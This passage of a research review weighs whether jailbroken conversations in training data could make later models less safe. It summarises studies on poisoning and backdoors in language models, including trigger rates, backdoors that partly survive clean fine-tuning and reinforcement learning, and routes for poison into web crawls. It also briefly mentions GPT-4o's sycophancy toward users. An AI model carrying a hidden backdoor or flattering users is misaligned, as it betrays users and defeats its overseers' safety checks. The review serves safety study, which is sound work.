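The rates above come from poisoned documents that were not conversations. When Hu and colleagues used sample conversations instead, the largest model's rates fell to 3.2% for the natural trigger and zero for the rare one. Jailbroken exchanges are also conversations, as was the poisoned data in Zhang and colleagues' failed jailbreak attack. The two studies suggest that ordinary jailbreak transcripts in a web crawl would have a weak effect after safety training, at least in small models. However, the rates in Hu and colleagues' study rose with model size, and these experiments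 don't establish whether that trend continues to the size of commercial models.

Results are also mixed for poison introduced after pre-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40–49%, and that the backdoor partly survived subsequent reinforcement learning.

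In both pre-training studies, the researchers added the poison to the data themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia as someone copies it for training, and Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study showing that poison can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines. An organised attacker could therefore get poison into a training set, but would repeat one message many times, whereas ordinary users' jailbreaks cover many subjects and share no trigger.

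### From a user's jailbreak to a deployed successor

The table shows which steps each study included. "Assumed" means that the researchers placed the text in the training data themselves.

| Study | Source of the text | Kept and selected | Effect of training tested | Later clean training tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Prepared answers of a kind the model would give | Assumed | Yes | No |
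| Betley and colleagues | Prepared insecure code | Assumed | Yes | Only in work they cite |
| Kabir and Tiganj | Prepared answers, or the model's own | Assumed | Yes | No |
| Nief and colleagues | A teacher model | Basic format filter | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prepared documents | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Documents written by another model | Assumed | Yes | Yes |

The provider's own selection of training data is the least tested step, because these studies contain no evidence about how many jailbroken answers get through a commercial provider's filters.

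None of the studies documents a deployed model that became less safe because ordinary users had jailbroken its predecessor, though such a case could exist without being public. The nearest real event that Hillel and colleagues mention is OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in GPT-4o. They cite it to illustrate a risk of learning from user feedback, but it is not evidence that jailbreaks had accumulated in the model.

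A user's report that a new version of a model answers a request the old one refused is only anecdotal evidence that earlier jailbreaks caused the change. The developer may also have changed the base model, the refusal training and the safety filters, and the answer may have been a chance result of random sampling. Only the developer could separate these causes, by training another copy of the new version without the jailbroken conversations.
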